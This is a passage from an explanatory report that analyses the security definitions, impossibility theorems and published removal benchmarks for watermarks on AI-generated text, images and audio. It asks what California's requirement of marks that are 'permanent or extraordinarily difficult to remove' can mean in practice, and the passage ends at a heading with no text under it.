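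Other work uses different channels. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023), the mark survives if the attacker leaves a long enough run of words or word fragments intact. Golowich and Moitra (2024) let the attacker choose which symbols to insert, replace and delete, up to a fixed share. In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024), Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues prove that Christ and Gunn's codes also withstand edits that depend on coded messages the attacker has already seen.

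Small differences between channels can make a robustness theorem false. In an earlier version of their paper, Christ and Gunn assumed that the damage to one block of text would not depend on the key. But in a long response, an editor could read the earlier blocks, which carry information about the key, before changing a later one. This made their robustness claim incorrect, and they fixed it by adding another layer of masking. SB 1000's list of "minor modifications" could similarly serve as a class of edits, but someone would have to state how much cropping or compression it covers and whether an attacker may combine edits.

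### Forging a mark

The false-positive rate concerns people who have nothing to do with the watermark. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) instead considers an attacker who collects watermarked outputs and uses them to frame the model's owner. Under its definition, a watermark is *unforgeable* if no efficient attacker can produce content that the detector flags but is far from every output the attacker has seen.

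The strict standard of a digital signature would conflict with robustness, since a lightly edited text that still passed the detector would count as a forgery. Lin and colleagues use a *closeness test* to avoid this conflict. The test decides whether one text approximately copies part of another. In a scheme that is both robust and unforgeable, the detector flags a text if and only if it is close to a genuine output that the attacker saw.

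Someone still has to choose the closeness test, and Lin and colleagues doubt that a single test can settle every attribution question. Adding an insult to a marked paragraph might leave the text "close" to the original but completely change its meaning. Their scheme can therefore also recover most of the original passage, so that a person can compare the two. This may be more useful than a yes-or-no answer for applying the words "tamper with" in California's amended phrase.

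### Why one proof can't stand in for another

These properties are largely independent of each other. For example, Christ and colleagues' 2023 watermark is undetectable, but Christ and Gunn describe it as easy to remove, because its detector works only if many long stretches of text remain unchanged. A text watermark by Kuditipudi and colleagues is about as robust as the pseudorandom codes, but someone who compares enough outputs can detect it.

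An unmarked model paired with a detector that flags everything is undetectable and impossible to defeat by removal, but its false-positive rate is 100%. Some pseudorandom codes let anyone embed a mark with a public key, while only the key's owner can detect it. These codes can be undetectable and robust, but by design anyone can forge the mark. A conventional signature pasted at the end of a text is very hard to forge, but anyone can see it and delete it.

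Unforgeability implies a low false-positive rate for people who have never seen the key or a marked output, because an attacker in the forgery game can ignore both. No similar implication holds for removal, so a proof of undetectability is not evidence that a mark is hard to remove.

### What the attacker may see and query

*Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (Lee and Chang, 2026) arranges attacks on image watermarks into levels. In the level names, IND stands for indistinguishability, REM stands for removal, and a higher number means a stronger attacker.

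| Level | What the attacker receives | Goal | Schemes that meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IND0 | One sample, marked or unmarked | Tell which it is | Gaussian Shading |
| IND1 | Many marked and unmarked samples, then one to judge | Tell which it is | The pseudorandom-code watermark, GS++, boundary hiding, Lee and Chang's scheme |
| REM1 | Many marked and unmarked samples, then a new marked one | Remove the mark with a limited change | Boundary hiding, Lee and Chang's scheme |
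| REM2 | The same, plus answers from the detector to a batch of queries | Remove the mark with a limited change | Lee and Chang's scheme |

Gaussian Shading meets IND1 in theory, but developers often reuse random values to speed up detection, which leaves a pattern across many images. The pseudorandom-code watermark meets IND1 but not REM1. An attacker without the key can't tell marked images from unmarked ones, but one who already knows that an image is marked can use the published design to work out which small changes would damage the watermark most. *Boundary hiding*, a defence from earlier work, conceals this information with a secret transformation of the random numbers, but it works only while the attacker can't use the detector.

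Lee and Chang's removal games have no quality function. The attacker may change the image's underlying list of numbers by at most an amount σ, and they compare the result with what someone could achieve by adding random noise. A scheme is secure with factor c if

Pr[ the attacker succeeds with budget σ ] − Pr[ random noise of size cσ succeeds ]

is at most negligible. For their own scheme they proved this with c = √2. The scheme combines a permanent secret transformation with a new one for each image, and the proof allows for an attacker who learns which half of the dimensions belongs to which transformation. Such an attacker can put the whole budget into one half. If there are d dimensions, each dimension in that half receives σ²/(d/2) of noise energy, which equals (√2σ)²/d. This is what noise √2 times as large would deliver if spread over all the dimensions.

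The theorem guarantees only that a skilled attacker can do little better than random noise of size √2σ. If that noise removed the mark 90% of the time, an attacker could do as well and the scheme would still be secure by this definition. Someone has to measure separately how well plain noise works. In Lee and Chang's tests, it removed 8% of simple marks at the largest size they tried. The budget also applies to the underlying numbers, not the visible picture, so the proof doesn't cover an attacker who exploits errors in converting the picture back into numbers or who substitutes a different picture. The scheme is a weak watermark in Zhang and colleagues' terms, though its proof is unusually good.

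### The level that California's law implies

REM1 is too low a level for California's law because the law requires a public detection tool. Lee and Chang say they defined REM2 because public detectors are spreading. Google now lets the public check content for its SynthID watermark and has announced an interface for other software. Anthropic has announced a similar interface for its text watermarks.

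A REM2 attacker still has less access than the California tool allows. The attacker must submit all queries together, before receiving the image to be cleaned, whereas a user of the tool can adapt each query to the previous answer. Lee and Chang call the game with adaptive queries REM3 and leave it open. They expect that an attacker with enough queries could probably learn their scheme's secrets. The California tool also has to output any provenance information it finds, which may reveal more than the yes or no that a REM2 attacker receives. Read literally, the law therefore implies a level of security that none of the schemes in the table provably meets.

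Limits on queries could narrow the gap. Lee and Chang defeated boundary hiding for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with a budget of 16,384² queries, or about 268 million. The attack took roughly 23 hours on five graphics processors because they ran the detector themselves. If a public tool allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, the same attack would take about 268,000 account-days. An attacker with many accounts could still finish, and would only have to do so once, because the recovered secret works on every later image. The "reasonable limits" on access that California allows therefore affect the watermark's security as well as the tool's convenience.

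A detector that runs on the user's own device, which the European Commission would prefer, allows no such limit. Lin and colleagues cover an attacker who holds the detector's key and can query the marked model at will, but only for text and for edits that replace symbols one for one. Lee and Chang cover images but restrict the attacker's queries. Neither proof covers an attacker who has an AI image and unrestricted use of the detector.

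### Concrete numbers in place of "negligible"

Most of these theorems show that the attacker's advantage is at most "negligible". This is defined in terms of a *security parameter* λ, which often sets the length of the secret key. A probability is negligible if, as λ grows, it eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ², 1/λ³ and the reciprocal of every higher power of λ. Such security is *asymptotic*, meaning that it describes a trend as keys get longer. For example, a success rate of 2^(−λ/100) is negligible, but it is about 41% when λ is 128.

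*Concrete* security describes how much computation an attacker uses and how likely the attack is to succeed at the parameter sizes in use. Cryptographers often express the computation in bits. A scheme has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations. An attorney general would sue over one product with one key length, so a trend across all key lengths would not be enough to decide the case.

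Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, calculated how many operations it takes to attack what they describe as the only practical pseudorandom code. In one case, they could detect the watermark without the secret key in 2^22 operations, which would take about four milliseconds on a computer performing a billion operations a second. For the image watermark, security against detection was below 46 bits, meaning that an attack takes fewer than 2^46 operations, or at most about 20 hours on the same computer. Security against removal was below 60 bits, which corresponds to at most about 37 years on one such computer or two weeks on a thousand.

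For the text version, no code of up to 2^17 symbols reached more than 75 bits of security against removal. Reaching 128 bits would require more than 2^24 symbols (about 17 million), while Wang and colleagues put the longest output of leading language models at 2^15 tokens (about 33,000). Better parameters and a revised way of generating keys would fix some of the other weaknesses. When Wang and colleagues built the text watermark into a DeepSeek model, they found that text of reasonable quality had too little entropy for the scheme's own detector to find the mark.

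None of this contradicts Christ and Gunn's theorems, which describe the trend and assume that certain mathematical problems are hard. Those assumptions need the same scrutiny as the sizes. An anonymous reviewer pointed out that one of them was false at the setting Christ and Gunn had chosen, so they had to change the setting, though they kept their results.

Some concrete numbers are easy to obtain. Lee and Chang's detector for Stable Diffusion 2.1 compares 8,192 signs with the pattern it expects, and flags the image if fewer than t of them disagree. In an unmarked image each sign agrees or disagrees like a coin toss, so the false-positive rate is the chance of getting fewer than t heads in 8,192 tosses:

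2^(−8192) × [ C(8192, 0) + C(8192, 1) + … + C(8192, t − 1) ],

where C(8192, i) is the number of ways to choose i signs out of 8,192. By this formula, a detector can accept disagreement on about 44% of the signs and still have a false-positive rate of only 2^(−100). A regulator could require a company to publish this figure today. A comparable figure for removal would need a stated attacker and a stated budget.

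### "Permanent" and "technically feasible"

The word "permanent" places no limit on the attacker's resources, so the mark would have to withstand an attacker with unlimited time, money and computing power. No useful watermark can do this under Zhang and colleagues' winning condition, because the attacker could create equally good content from scratch, and a detector with a low false-positive rate would almost never flag it.

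"Permanent" makes more sense for a narrow class of edits. Lin and colleagues note that the publicly detectable text watermark withstands even attackers with unlimited computing power, but only if a long enough run of text stays intact. California's phrase offers "extraordinarily difficult" as an alternative, so a provider never has to achieve literal permanence.

A security game cannot express "technically feasible", because it tests whether an attacker can beat one scheme, while feasibility depends on what other schemes could have achieved for the same content at an acceptable cost. A regulator could run the same game on several products, but ranking them would require deciding which attacks matter most.

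The table below matches the law's words to the parts of a game. The last column lists what only a policy choice can fill.

| Wording in California's law | Part of the game | What published definitions supply | Policy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "remove" | Winning condition | The detector finds nothing, and quality falls by at most γ | The value of γ, the measure of quality, and whether a substitute picture counts |
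| "tamper with" | A further winning condition | The detector accepts content far from any genuine output | Whether the words cover forgery, and which content counts as close |
| "extraordinarily difficult" | Budget and success rate | Units such as operations, queries and size of change | The size of the budget and the highest acceptable success rate |
| "permanent" | Unlimited budget | Proofs for narrow classes of edits | Whether to enforce the word literally |
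| None, for the remover | Knowledge and access | The levels IND0 to REM2, and attackers who hold the detector's key | Which attacker the mark must withstand |
| Public detection tool | Detector queries | Proofs for batches of queries (REM2) | The limit on queries, and how much the tool reveals |
| None, for false alarms | False-positive rate | An exact formula for some schemes | The highest acceptable rate |
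| "technically feasible" | None | Nothing, since a game judges one scheme at a time | Which alternatives to compare, at what cost, and how to rank them |

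## What no watermark can guarantee

The impossibility theorem of Zhang and colleagues is the main theoretical reason to doubt that any provider can deliver a mark that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove". It applies to attackers with two particular abilities, and how much it matters for the law depends on those conditions.

### The impossibility theorem

The attacker must first be able to judge how good a response to a given prompt is, at least up to the standard of the watermarked model's own output. Zhang and colleagues call this ability a *quality oracle*, where an oracle is a black box that answers one kind of question.

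The attacker also needs a *perturbation oracle*, which takes a response and returns a slightly different one, such as the same essay with a few words replaced. The oracle may spoil the response most of the time, but its chance of preserving quality must always be at least some fixed positive number, ε_pert. A series of these changes must be able to lead from any good response to any other without passing through a bad one, and must not fall into a fixed cycle. Under these conditions, a long enough series of random changes produces a response that does not depend on the original. The number of successful changes this takes is the *mixing time*.

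Suppose that a watermark has a false-positive rate of at most ε_pos, and let t be the longest mixing time for any model and prompt. The theorem states that a single attacker can then defeat the watermark for every model and every prompt, in the sense of producing an unflagged response at least as good as the original, with a probability of about

(1 − ε_pos) / 2.

The attacker needs at most on the order of t / ε_pert calls to the perturbation oracle. With a false-positive rate of 10% and changes that preserve quality half the time, the attacker succeeds about 45% of the time. This is about half the ceiling of 1 − ε_pos, because this version guarantees success only when the original response is of roughly median quality or better. A longer version also covers weaker responses and brings the success rate arbitrarily close to the ceiling.

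In the proof, the attacker repeatedly changes the marked response, keeping a change only if the result is at least as good as the original. After enough changes, the response is practically a random draw from all the good responses, and the odds of each depend only on how the attacker makes changes, not on the secret key. To the detector, the final response is therefore like one written without the watermarked model, and a detector with a low false-positive rate must let nearly all such responses pass. Keeping the detector secret would not help, because the attacker doesn't need the key, the detector or even the name of the watermarking scheme.

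Zhang and colleagues argue that both abilities are realistic and will become more common. Checking a response is usually no harder than writing one, so a model that can write a good essay should be able to grade one, and the watermarked model could itself serve as the judge. Some prompts, such as a request for the solution to a set of equations in a fixed format, don't allow small changes to the answer, but answers with so little entropy can't carry a watermark either.

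### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a guarantee against every attacker with these abilities. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026) point out in *Watermarking* that this does not mean every deployed watermark is useless. Zhang and colleagues themselves list uses for weak watermarks, which resist only a specified set of changes. They write that such a watermark can help developers keep AI output out of training data, make cheating or misinformation harder, and trace exact copies, but that it will not stop a determined attacker.

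The theorem also does not show that removing a watermark takes little effort. The effort depends on the mixing time, which is the number of successful changes a response needs before it loses all trace of its origin, and the theorem gives no figure for it. If the number is a billion, the attack is possible in theory but nobody will carry it out. However, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the effort, so a different attack might need far less.

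In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested the assumptions for text. They took two responses to the same prompt, altered one up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which response the result came from. If the changes had mixed the text thoroughly, the models could only have guessed. They identified the origin in all 4,555 tests, although a few cases needed stronger models than the first. Automated judges of quality were also unreliable. The best scored 77.4% against human judgments on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong approvals and wrong rejections. The full attack removed the watermark about 26% of the time, or about 10% after allowing for cases where human reviewers found a drop in quality.

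These results are better evidence of how much effort this attack takes than of how safe watermarks are. A text can lose its watermark long before it loses every trace of its origin, and a quarter of the attacks succeeded even though no text had mixed fully. The judges were models from around 2024, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attack viable. They also tested only three text watermarks, whereas California's law covers images, video and audio.

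Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small changes can connect all the good responses. Someone turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* a few words at a time would probably pass through muddled mixtures of the two, which a strict judge would reject. If small changes can't connect separate groups of good responses, one of the theorem's conditions fails and it no longer guarantees that the attack succeeds, although the attacker may still find an unmarked response within the starting group. They note that larger changes, or a tolerance for brief dips in quality, might reconnect the groups.

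### Telling machine text from human text

Another impossibility result applies to detectors in general, including those that look for signs of machine authorship in unwatermarked text. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) compared human and machine text by their *total variation distance*, d. This is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any one set of texts. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

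They rated detectors by *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing earns 0.5 and a perfect detector earns 1. They proved that every detector satisfies

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + d − d²/2.

If d is 0.1, no detector can exceed 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is not much better than guessing.

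The bound follows from the definition of d, because a detector's rate of flagging machine text can exceed its rate of flagging human text by at most d. If d is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of machine texts. To catch 90% at the same false-positive rate, d must be at least 0.89. At that distance AUROC can be as high as 0.994, so a detector with a nearly perfect AUROC may still miss a tenth of machine texts when it wrongly flags 1% of human texts. A provider that reports only an AUROC therefore omits the detection and false-positive rates a regulator would need.

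Sadasivan and colleagues expect detection to get harder as models imitate people more closely. Their estimates of the distance d did fall as models grew. But because the true distance is extremely hard to measure, they based these estimates on artificial data and four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model.

A watermark is designed to increase d, the distance between marked and human text. Suppose a detector flags 95% of marked texts and 1% of human ones. Then d is at least 0.94, the difference between those rates, and the bound on AUROC rises to at least about 0.998. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be close to one for a watermarked model. Even a watermark that is undetectable without the key can create this distance, because only someone with the key can use it. Editing can lower the bound again, since a paraphrase may bring marked text closer to human text. The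 formula does not give the size of this effect, which depends on the watermark and the edit.

The bound also gets weaker as the detector sees more text from the same source. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports a proof that the distance between two sources approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent samples grows. If d is 0.1 for a single post, it is above 0.99 for a thousand independent posts, by a standard inequality. This could help a platform judging an account, but not a teacher with one short essay.

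### What a watermark can survive

Positive results avoid Zhang and colleagues' theorem by limiting what the attacker may do. Delbianco and colleagues calculated the damage from one class of edits to a text watermark. In the type they consider, the evidence from each token (a word or word fragment) depends on that token and the h tokens before it. If an editor without the key replaces each token independently with probability δ, the average signal falls to a share

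(1 − δ)^(h+1)

of its original strength. With h at 4 and one token in ten replaced, 59% of the signal remains. The amount of text the detector needs grows with the inverse square of that share, so it needs about 2.9 times as much as before. If the editor replaces 30% of the tokens, only 17% of the signal remains and the detector needs about 35 times as much text. A provider could state a limit of this kind and an auditor could check it, although a person who rewrites whole sentences does not replace tokens independently.

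*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) defines robustness for a named set of transformations, requiring the detector to find the mark with a probability of at least 1 − ε after any of them. It proves that a watermark anyone can detect exists if one can combine a digital signature, an ordinary watermark with room to carry the signature, and a method of summarising content that is stable under editing. The resulting watermark is guaranteed to survive only those transformations that both the summary and the ordinary watermark survive, and their error rates add up.

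How much damage could any such guarantee cover? Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, answered this for content treated as a string of symbols from an alphabet of size q. No detector with a low false-positive rate can reliably recognise the mark once an editor can change more than a share

1 − 1/q

of the symbols, even if the editor changes each symbol independently of the others. For bits, where q is 2, the limit is half.

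If an editor replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss, about half the bits change and the string becomes random and unrelated to the key. A detector that rarely flags random strings will rarely flag this one. Francati and colleagues need no assumption about the attacker's ability to judge quality. Tolerating more false alarms hardly helps, since a detector that may flag 10% of unrelated strings would still miss about 90% of strings damaged slightly beyond the limit.

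Below the limit, detection is possible. In Francati and colleagues' construction, the secret key is a random string that also serves as the mark, and the detector counts how many symbols of a candidate string differ from it. If the symbols are bits, an unrelated string differs from the key in about half its positions, while a mark with 40% of its bits flipped differs in about 40%. If the string is long enough, the detector can easily tell the two apart. Christ and Gunn's pseudorandom codes reach the same limit for independent changes to bits, so no code can tolerate a larger share of such errors.

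This limit concerns damage to hidden symbols, not visible damage. In the image watermark built on Christ and Gunn's codes, the detector must estimate the signs of the generator's starting numbers from the finished picture. Even in an unedited picture, it recovers only about 90% of them correctly, which uses up part of the margin for errors. Francati and colleagues found that a routine edit, made up of operations on SB 1000's list of minor modifications, changed nearly half the signs while the picture looked almost the same. The theorem does not strictly cover that edit, because the damage is not independent and random. But the edit does show that a mark with an optimal guarantee for its hidden bits can still fail under changes that California's legislature considers minor.

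### Whether the law demands the impossible

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write that legislation has passed "calling for measures that are not technically feasible", and they give California's phrase as an example. They explain in a footnote that novices can easily remove visible labels, and that "sophisticated actors" can remove even the most robust imperceptible marks. They expect the most advanced attackers, such as those working for states, to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and *fingerprints* (identifiers that software computes from the content and stores in a separate database). Microsoft offers generative AI and so has an interest in lighter duties, but the technical claims don't depend on its word. Part of the objection no longer applies, because SB 1000 ended the duty to offer a visible label.

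The opposing argument is that feasibility clauses already limit the duty. Delbianco and colleagues write that Article 50(2) of the EU law "is not an absolute command" because its requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. California's Act has a similar clause, which Young and colleagues mention in their footnote. Both sides therefore accept that the law contains a limit, but they leave unsettled how much of the duty remains once a court applies it.

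A literal reading of "permanent" supports Microsoft's position. Francati and colleagues' limit rules out a mark that survives every edit, at least for marks they can model as a string of symbols. Zhang and colleagues' theorem also supports Microsoft's position, if a court counts replacing the picture with a substitute as removing the mark.

The feasibility clause excuses the provider from this literal duty. But courts generally try to give every word of a statute some effect, and "permanent" would have almost none if no provider could feasibly make a permanent mark. A milder reading may be available. The original Act also lets a provider convey the required information through a link to a "permanent" website. Since no website is indestructible, the word there seems to mean "intended to last". If it means the same for the mark, it excludes marks that expire or disappear in ordinary handling,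 and a weak watermark could meet that requirement.

The theorems are weaker evidence that watermarks cannot be made "extraordinarily difficult" to remove. Zhang and colleagues put no figure on the mixing time, so their result allows for removal that is possible but extremely expensive. Young and colleagues rely instead on experiments in which researchers removed image and audio watermarks with little loss of quality. These experiments are stronger evidence about cost, but they apply to particular watermarks at a particular time, and a better watermark could overturn the conclusion.

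Under the feasibility clause, "extraordinarily difficult" means something like "as difficult as current technology allows". The law then requires nothing impossible, but it also sets no fixed minimum, and an enforcer would have to compare the provider's mark with stronger ones that were feasible.

The mathematical results could help with part of that comparison. If an edit randomised the hidden bits, no detector could have found the mark, so the provider should not be liable for missing it. But if a mark fails after random errors in 10% of its bits, the provider can't argue that detection was mathematically impossible, because published constructions tolerate far more. It could still argue that those constructions cost too much, don't suit its type of content, or lose too many bits when the detector reads the finished picture. An expert witness could examine these factual claims.

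Young and colleagues recommend that policymakers raise their expectations step by step as research produces methods that companies can deploy at scale. A feasibility clause already raises the standard in a similar way without new legislation, but it creates the moving target that Fábrega and colleagues describe. Under Microsoft's proposal, policymakers would decide when the standard has risen and could announce the change in advance, while under the clause a court may decide this after the provider has already chosen its mark.

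California's Act requires a public detection tool, but Young and colleagues advise providers not to open watermark detectors to the public without additional safeguards, such as several watermarks or unique keys. A court would have to decide whether to judge feasibility with that tool in place. If it does, "extraordinarily difficult" sets a weaker standard than it would for a mark with a private detector.

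## What watermark-removal tests have measured

If "extraordinarily difficult to remove" means "as difficult as current technology allows", a court needs evidence of how difficult that is. Researchers have published a good deal of it, mostly for images. Their tests measure how often a mark disappears when people handle content in ordinary ways, how often someone who knows nothing about the scheme can remove it, and how often someone who has studied the scheme can. These measurements are easy to confuse, but a mark that usually survives ordinary handling can fail very often against someone who has studied the scheme.

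Most tests report a *detection rate*, the share of marked items that the detector still recognises after an edit or attack. The removal rate is the remaining share. Tests often measure image quality with PSNR and LPIPS. *PSNR* (peak signal-to-noise ratio) compares two pictures pixel by pixel, in decibels, and higher values mean a closer match. At 40 dB a typical pixel is off by about 2.5 of 255 brightness levels, and at 30 dB by about 8. *LPIPS* uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to a person, and 0 means identical.

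Until 2024, developers mostly tested their own watermarks against edits they chose themselves. *WAVES* (An, Ding and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common test procedure for images and ranked attacks by a score that combined removal with several quality measures. It covered 20 attacks but only a few watermarks, and its results are now mainly of historical interest. Its successors are much larger, and some of its designers later organised the best-known removal contest.

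### Loss through ordinary processing

In the position paper *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) tested four watermarks published by large companies: Google's SynthID-Text and Meta's AudioSeal, PixelSeal and VideoSeal. They generated five samples for each and applied two everyday edits to every sample. The table gives the number of samples in which the detector still found the mark.

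| Watermark | Unedited | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text (text) | 4 of 5 | Paraphrase: 0 of 5 | Summary: 0 of 5 |
| AudioSeal (audio) | 5 of 5 | Playback speed: 0 of 5 | Noise: 1 of 5 |
| PixelSeal (images) | 5 of 5 | JPEG compression: 5 of 5 | Noise: 5 of 5 |
| VideoSeal (video) | 5 of 5 | Playback speed: 5 of 5 | Noise: 4 of 5 |

With five samples per cell, these figures are rough. A detector that finds the mark 45% of the time would miss it in all five samples about once in 20 tries. The text result is also less alarming than it looks. The unedited texts had almost no margin to lose, since one failed the threshold of 0.52 and the others passed by at most 0.007. A summary by another AI model is also a new text rather than an edited copy, and few people would call its lack of a watermark a defect. The audio result is harder to discount because the unedited clips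 all had the maximum score.

Nemecek and colleagues set the image and video thresholds at a false-positive rate of about 1%. For text and audio, they used the thresholds in the developers' documentation. Their results table has no quality score for the edits. The results also don't describe deployed products exactly. For example, the team ran SynthID-Text on an open Google model instead of Gemini because Gemini does not expose detection scores.

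*MarkMyWords*, a benchmark for text watermarks, reported more favourable results. A scheme by Kirchenbauer and colleagues could be detected in fewer than 100 tokens and withstood simple edits well, though text watermarks worked poorly on computer code. The two results are compatible, since a paraphrase changes far more words than a simple edit. Young and colleagues left text out of their main analysis, partly because text watermarks may produce high error rates, especially on short passages.

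For images the evidence is larger and better. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) reports that PixelSeal's decoder read 98.8% of the hidden bits correctly after ordinary JPEG compression of 85 pictures, and 98.0% on the worst group of pictures. At that setting the mark itself was close to invisible, at 48.3 dB. *Beyond Bit Matching* (2026) compares 13 image watermarks at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Under edits that change pixel values without moving the pixels, detectors recognised nine of the 13 at least 96% of the time. The other four ranged from 68% down to 43%. (One of the nine is the paper's own proposal.)

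Watermarks fail more often when an edit moves the pixels. *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the new benchmarks, covers 32 image watermarks. Many that were otherwise robust failed when the image was rotated by 30 degrees, although some recent designs include a component that finds the original orientation. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (2026) examines five methods for marking only part of an image and reports that two kinds of AI-assisted editing left all five below the threshold.

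A provider of AI images can therefore buy or download a mark that survives compression and most changes of colour or brightness. Under the milder reading of "permanent", a mark need only last through ordinary handling. Image marks look able to meet that standard today for most of the edits on SB 1000's list of minor modifications. The small test above gives reason to doubt that audio marks can, though a change of playback speed is not on the list.

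### Removal by someone who knows nothing of the scheme

UnMarker is an attack that runs the same way on any image, without access to the detector or information about the watermark. Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2025. In *UnMarker* (2024), they tested it on seven watermarks, with 100 images each. They set the false-positive rate at about 1%, or 2% for the Tree-Ring watermark. As a control, they measured detection after cropping 10% off the picture.

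| Watermark | No edit | Crop only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| StegaStamp | 100% | 100% | 43% |
| Tree-Ring | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Yu1 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| PTW | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| Stable Signature | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| HiDDeN | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Yu2 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The control separates fragility in ordinary use from removal by the attack, which a single removal rate would have combined. Yu2 lost its mark to a simple crop, so its 0% in the last column is evidence of that fragility and not of the attack's effect. The other six survived the crop and then lost between 57% and 100% of their marks to the attack.

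Kassis and Hengartner count a watermark as defeated once detection falls below 50%. They reason that a suspicious picture is about as likely to be real as fake, so a coin toss would catch half the fakes. A United Nations University article on the attack repeats that anything below 50% is essentially worthless. This goes too far, because a coin toss also flags half of all genuine pictures. The StegaStamp detector flags only about 1% of them, and it still caught 43% of the watermarked fakes after the attack. If half the suspicious pictures are attacked fakes of this kind and the rest are genuine, a picture it flags is about 98% likely to be fake. However, the detector can no longer show that a picture it doesn't flag is genuine. The 43% rate was also measured on 100 images, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 33% to 53%, so StegaStamp may not have failed the test as defined.

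The 50% line hardly matters for the legal phrase, though, because removal is not extraordinarily difficult if an attacker can remove the mark from more than half of all pictures without needing any knowledge of the scheme. According to the United Nations University, the attack also takes at most two minutes per image on one data-centre graphics processor. The same article relays a figure that Kassis gave the press, that detection of SynthID, Google's commercial image watermark, fell from 100% to around 21%. The University of Waterloo's *Watermarks offer no defense against deepfakes* is less precise, reporting success "more than 50 per cent of the time" on several models, including SynthID. Neither source gives the number of SynthID images or the false-positive rate, so the SynthID figure is weaker evidence than the table.

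*Erasing the Invisible*, a contest at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, tested the same kind of attacker on a larger scale. *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,722 submissions from 298 teams. In the "black-box" track, contestants received 300 watermarked images and no information about the watermarks. The organisers used 10,000 unmarked images to set the false-positive rate at 0.1%. They combined eight measures of quality into one score, in which lower is better, and people checked the final rankings.

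*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team left the watermark detectable in 4.3% of the 300 images, or about 13, with a quality score of 0.136. The runner-up left it detectable in 6.3%, with a score of 0.158. Across both tracks, the five best teams removed the watermark from at least 89% of images on average.

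These contestants knew nothing about the scheme at the start, but they could submit results up to five times a day and see how many marks had survived. They also tuned their methods to the particular 300 images. The black-box track is therefore better evidence of what a patient specialist can do than of what someone can do by downloading a tool and running it once. UnMarker is closer to the second case.

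WARP is a broader test, in which Abud and colleagues ran 34 attacks, from compression to purpose-built removal, on 1,000 images from each of two collections, with the false-positive rate set at 0.01%. They produced more than 2.8 million processed images and concluded that no method was uniformly robust. Under the most efficient purpose-built attack, nearly every watermark held up until LPIPS reached about 0.12 and had failed by about 0.20. The clear exception was DCT CAISS, a 2011 scheme that uses no neural network. Its error rate stayed well below the level of random guessing even at an LPIPS of 0.35, but it failed abruptly under heavy blurring.

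### Removal by an adaptive attacker

In the second track of the NeurIPS contest, which the organisers called "beige-box", contestants received a description of the watermarking method but not its settings or the image generator. Half of the 300 images carried watermarks from a modified version of StegaStamp, and the other half from a modified version of Tree-Ring. Shamshad and colleagues won this track too. After their attack, 3.7% of the marks were still detectable, and the images had a quality score of 0.153.

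Their entry also shows a tradeoff between removal and image quality. An earlier version removed slightly more marks, leaving 2.3%, but damaged the pictures more, with a quality score of 0.192. For the StegaStamp images, the final version improved image quality, raising PSNR from 21.9 to 28.1 dB and reducing LPIPS from 0.264 to 0.078. The main computation for that watermark took less than two hours on a single graphics processor, and the team did not have to repeat it for each image. The attack required expertise more than computation, but Shamshad and colleagues do not quantify that expertise.

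The winners removed 96.3% of marks in the beige-box track, where they knew the watermarking scheme, and 95.7% in the black-box track, where they didn't. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowing the scheme, because the tracks used different images and, it seems, different sets of watermarks. For the same reason, another team's lower score in the beige-box track doesn't show that the knowledge hurts attackers. That team removed 87.3% of marks there, finishing third, and 93.7% in the black-box track, finishing second.

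A still stronger attacker has *white-box* access, meaning they have the detector itself and can compute how each small change to the picture affects the detector's output. *SpreadMark* (2026) reports a white-box test of its own proposed watermark. At a strong setting, which left the marked picture at 24 dB, with a typical pixel off by about 16 brightness levels, detection stayed at 98% or higher at every attack strength tried. At a weaker setting of 30 dB, with the same decoder, the attack removed the mark well before reaching the highest strength tried, as it did with all the competing watermarks in the comparison. A watermark can therefore resist a very capable attacker, at least against this attack, but few providers would accept the distortion of the 24 dB setting in every image they produce.

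None of these tests fully reproduces the situation of an attacker under California's law, who can check each picture with a public tool. Contestants at NeurIPS saw only a total for all their images, while the attacker in the SpreadMark test got far more information than a yes or no. There is also much less evidence from adaptive attacks than from fixed lists of attacks. Abud and colleagues concede that even WARP omits attacks fully adapted to a particular watermark, and that such attacks might change the results.

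### One watermark, two verdicts

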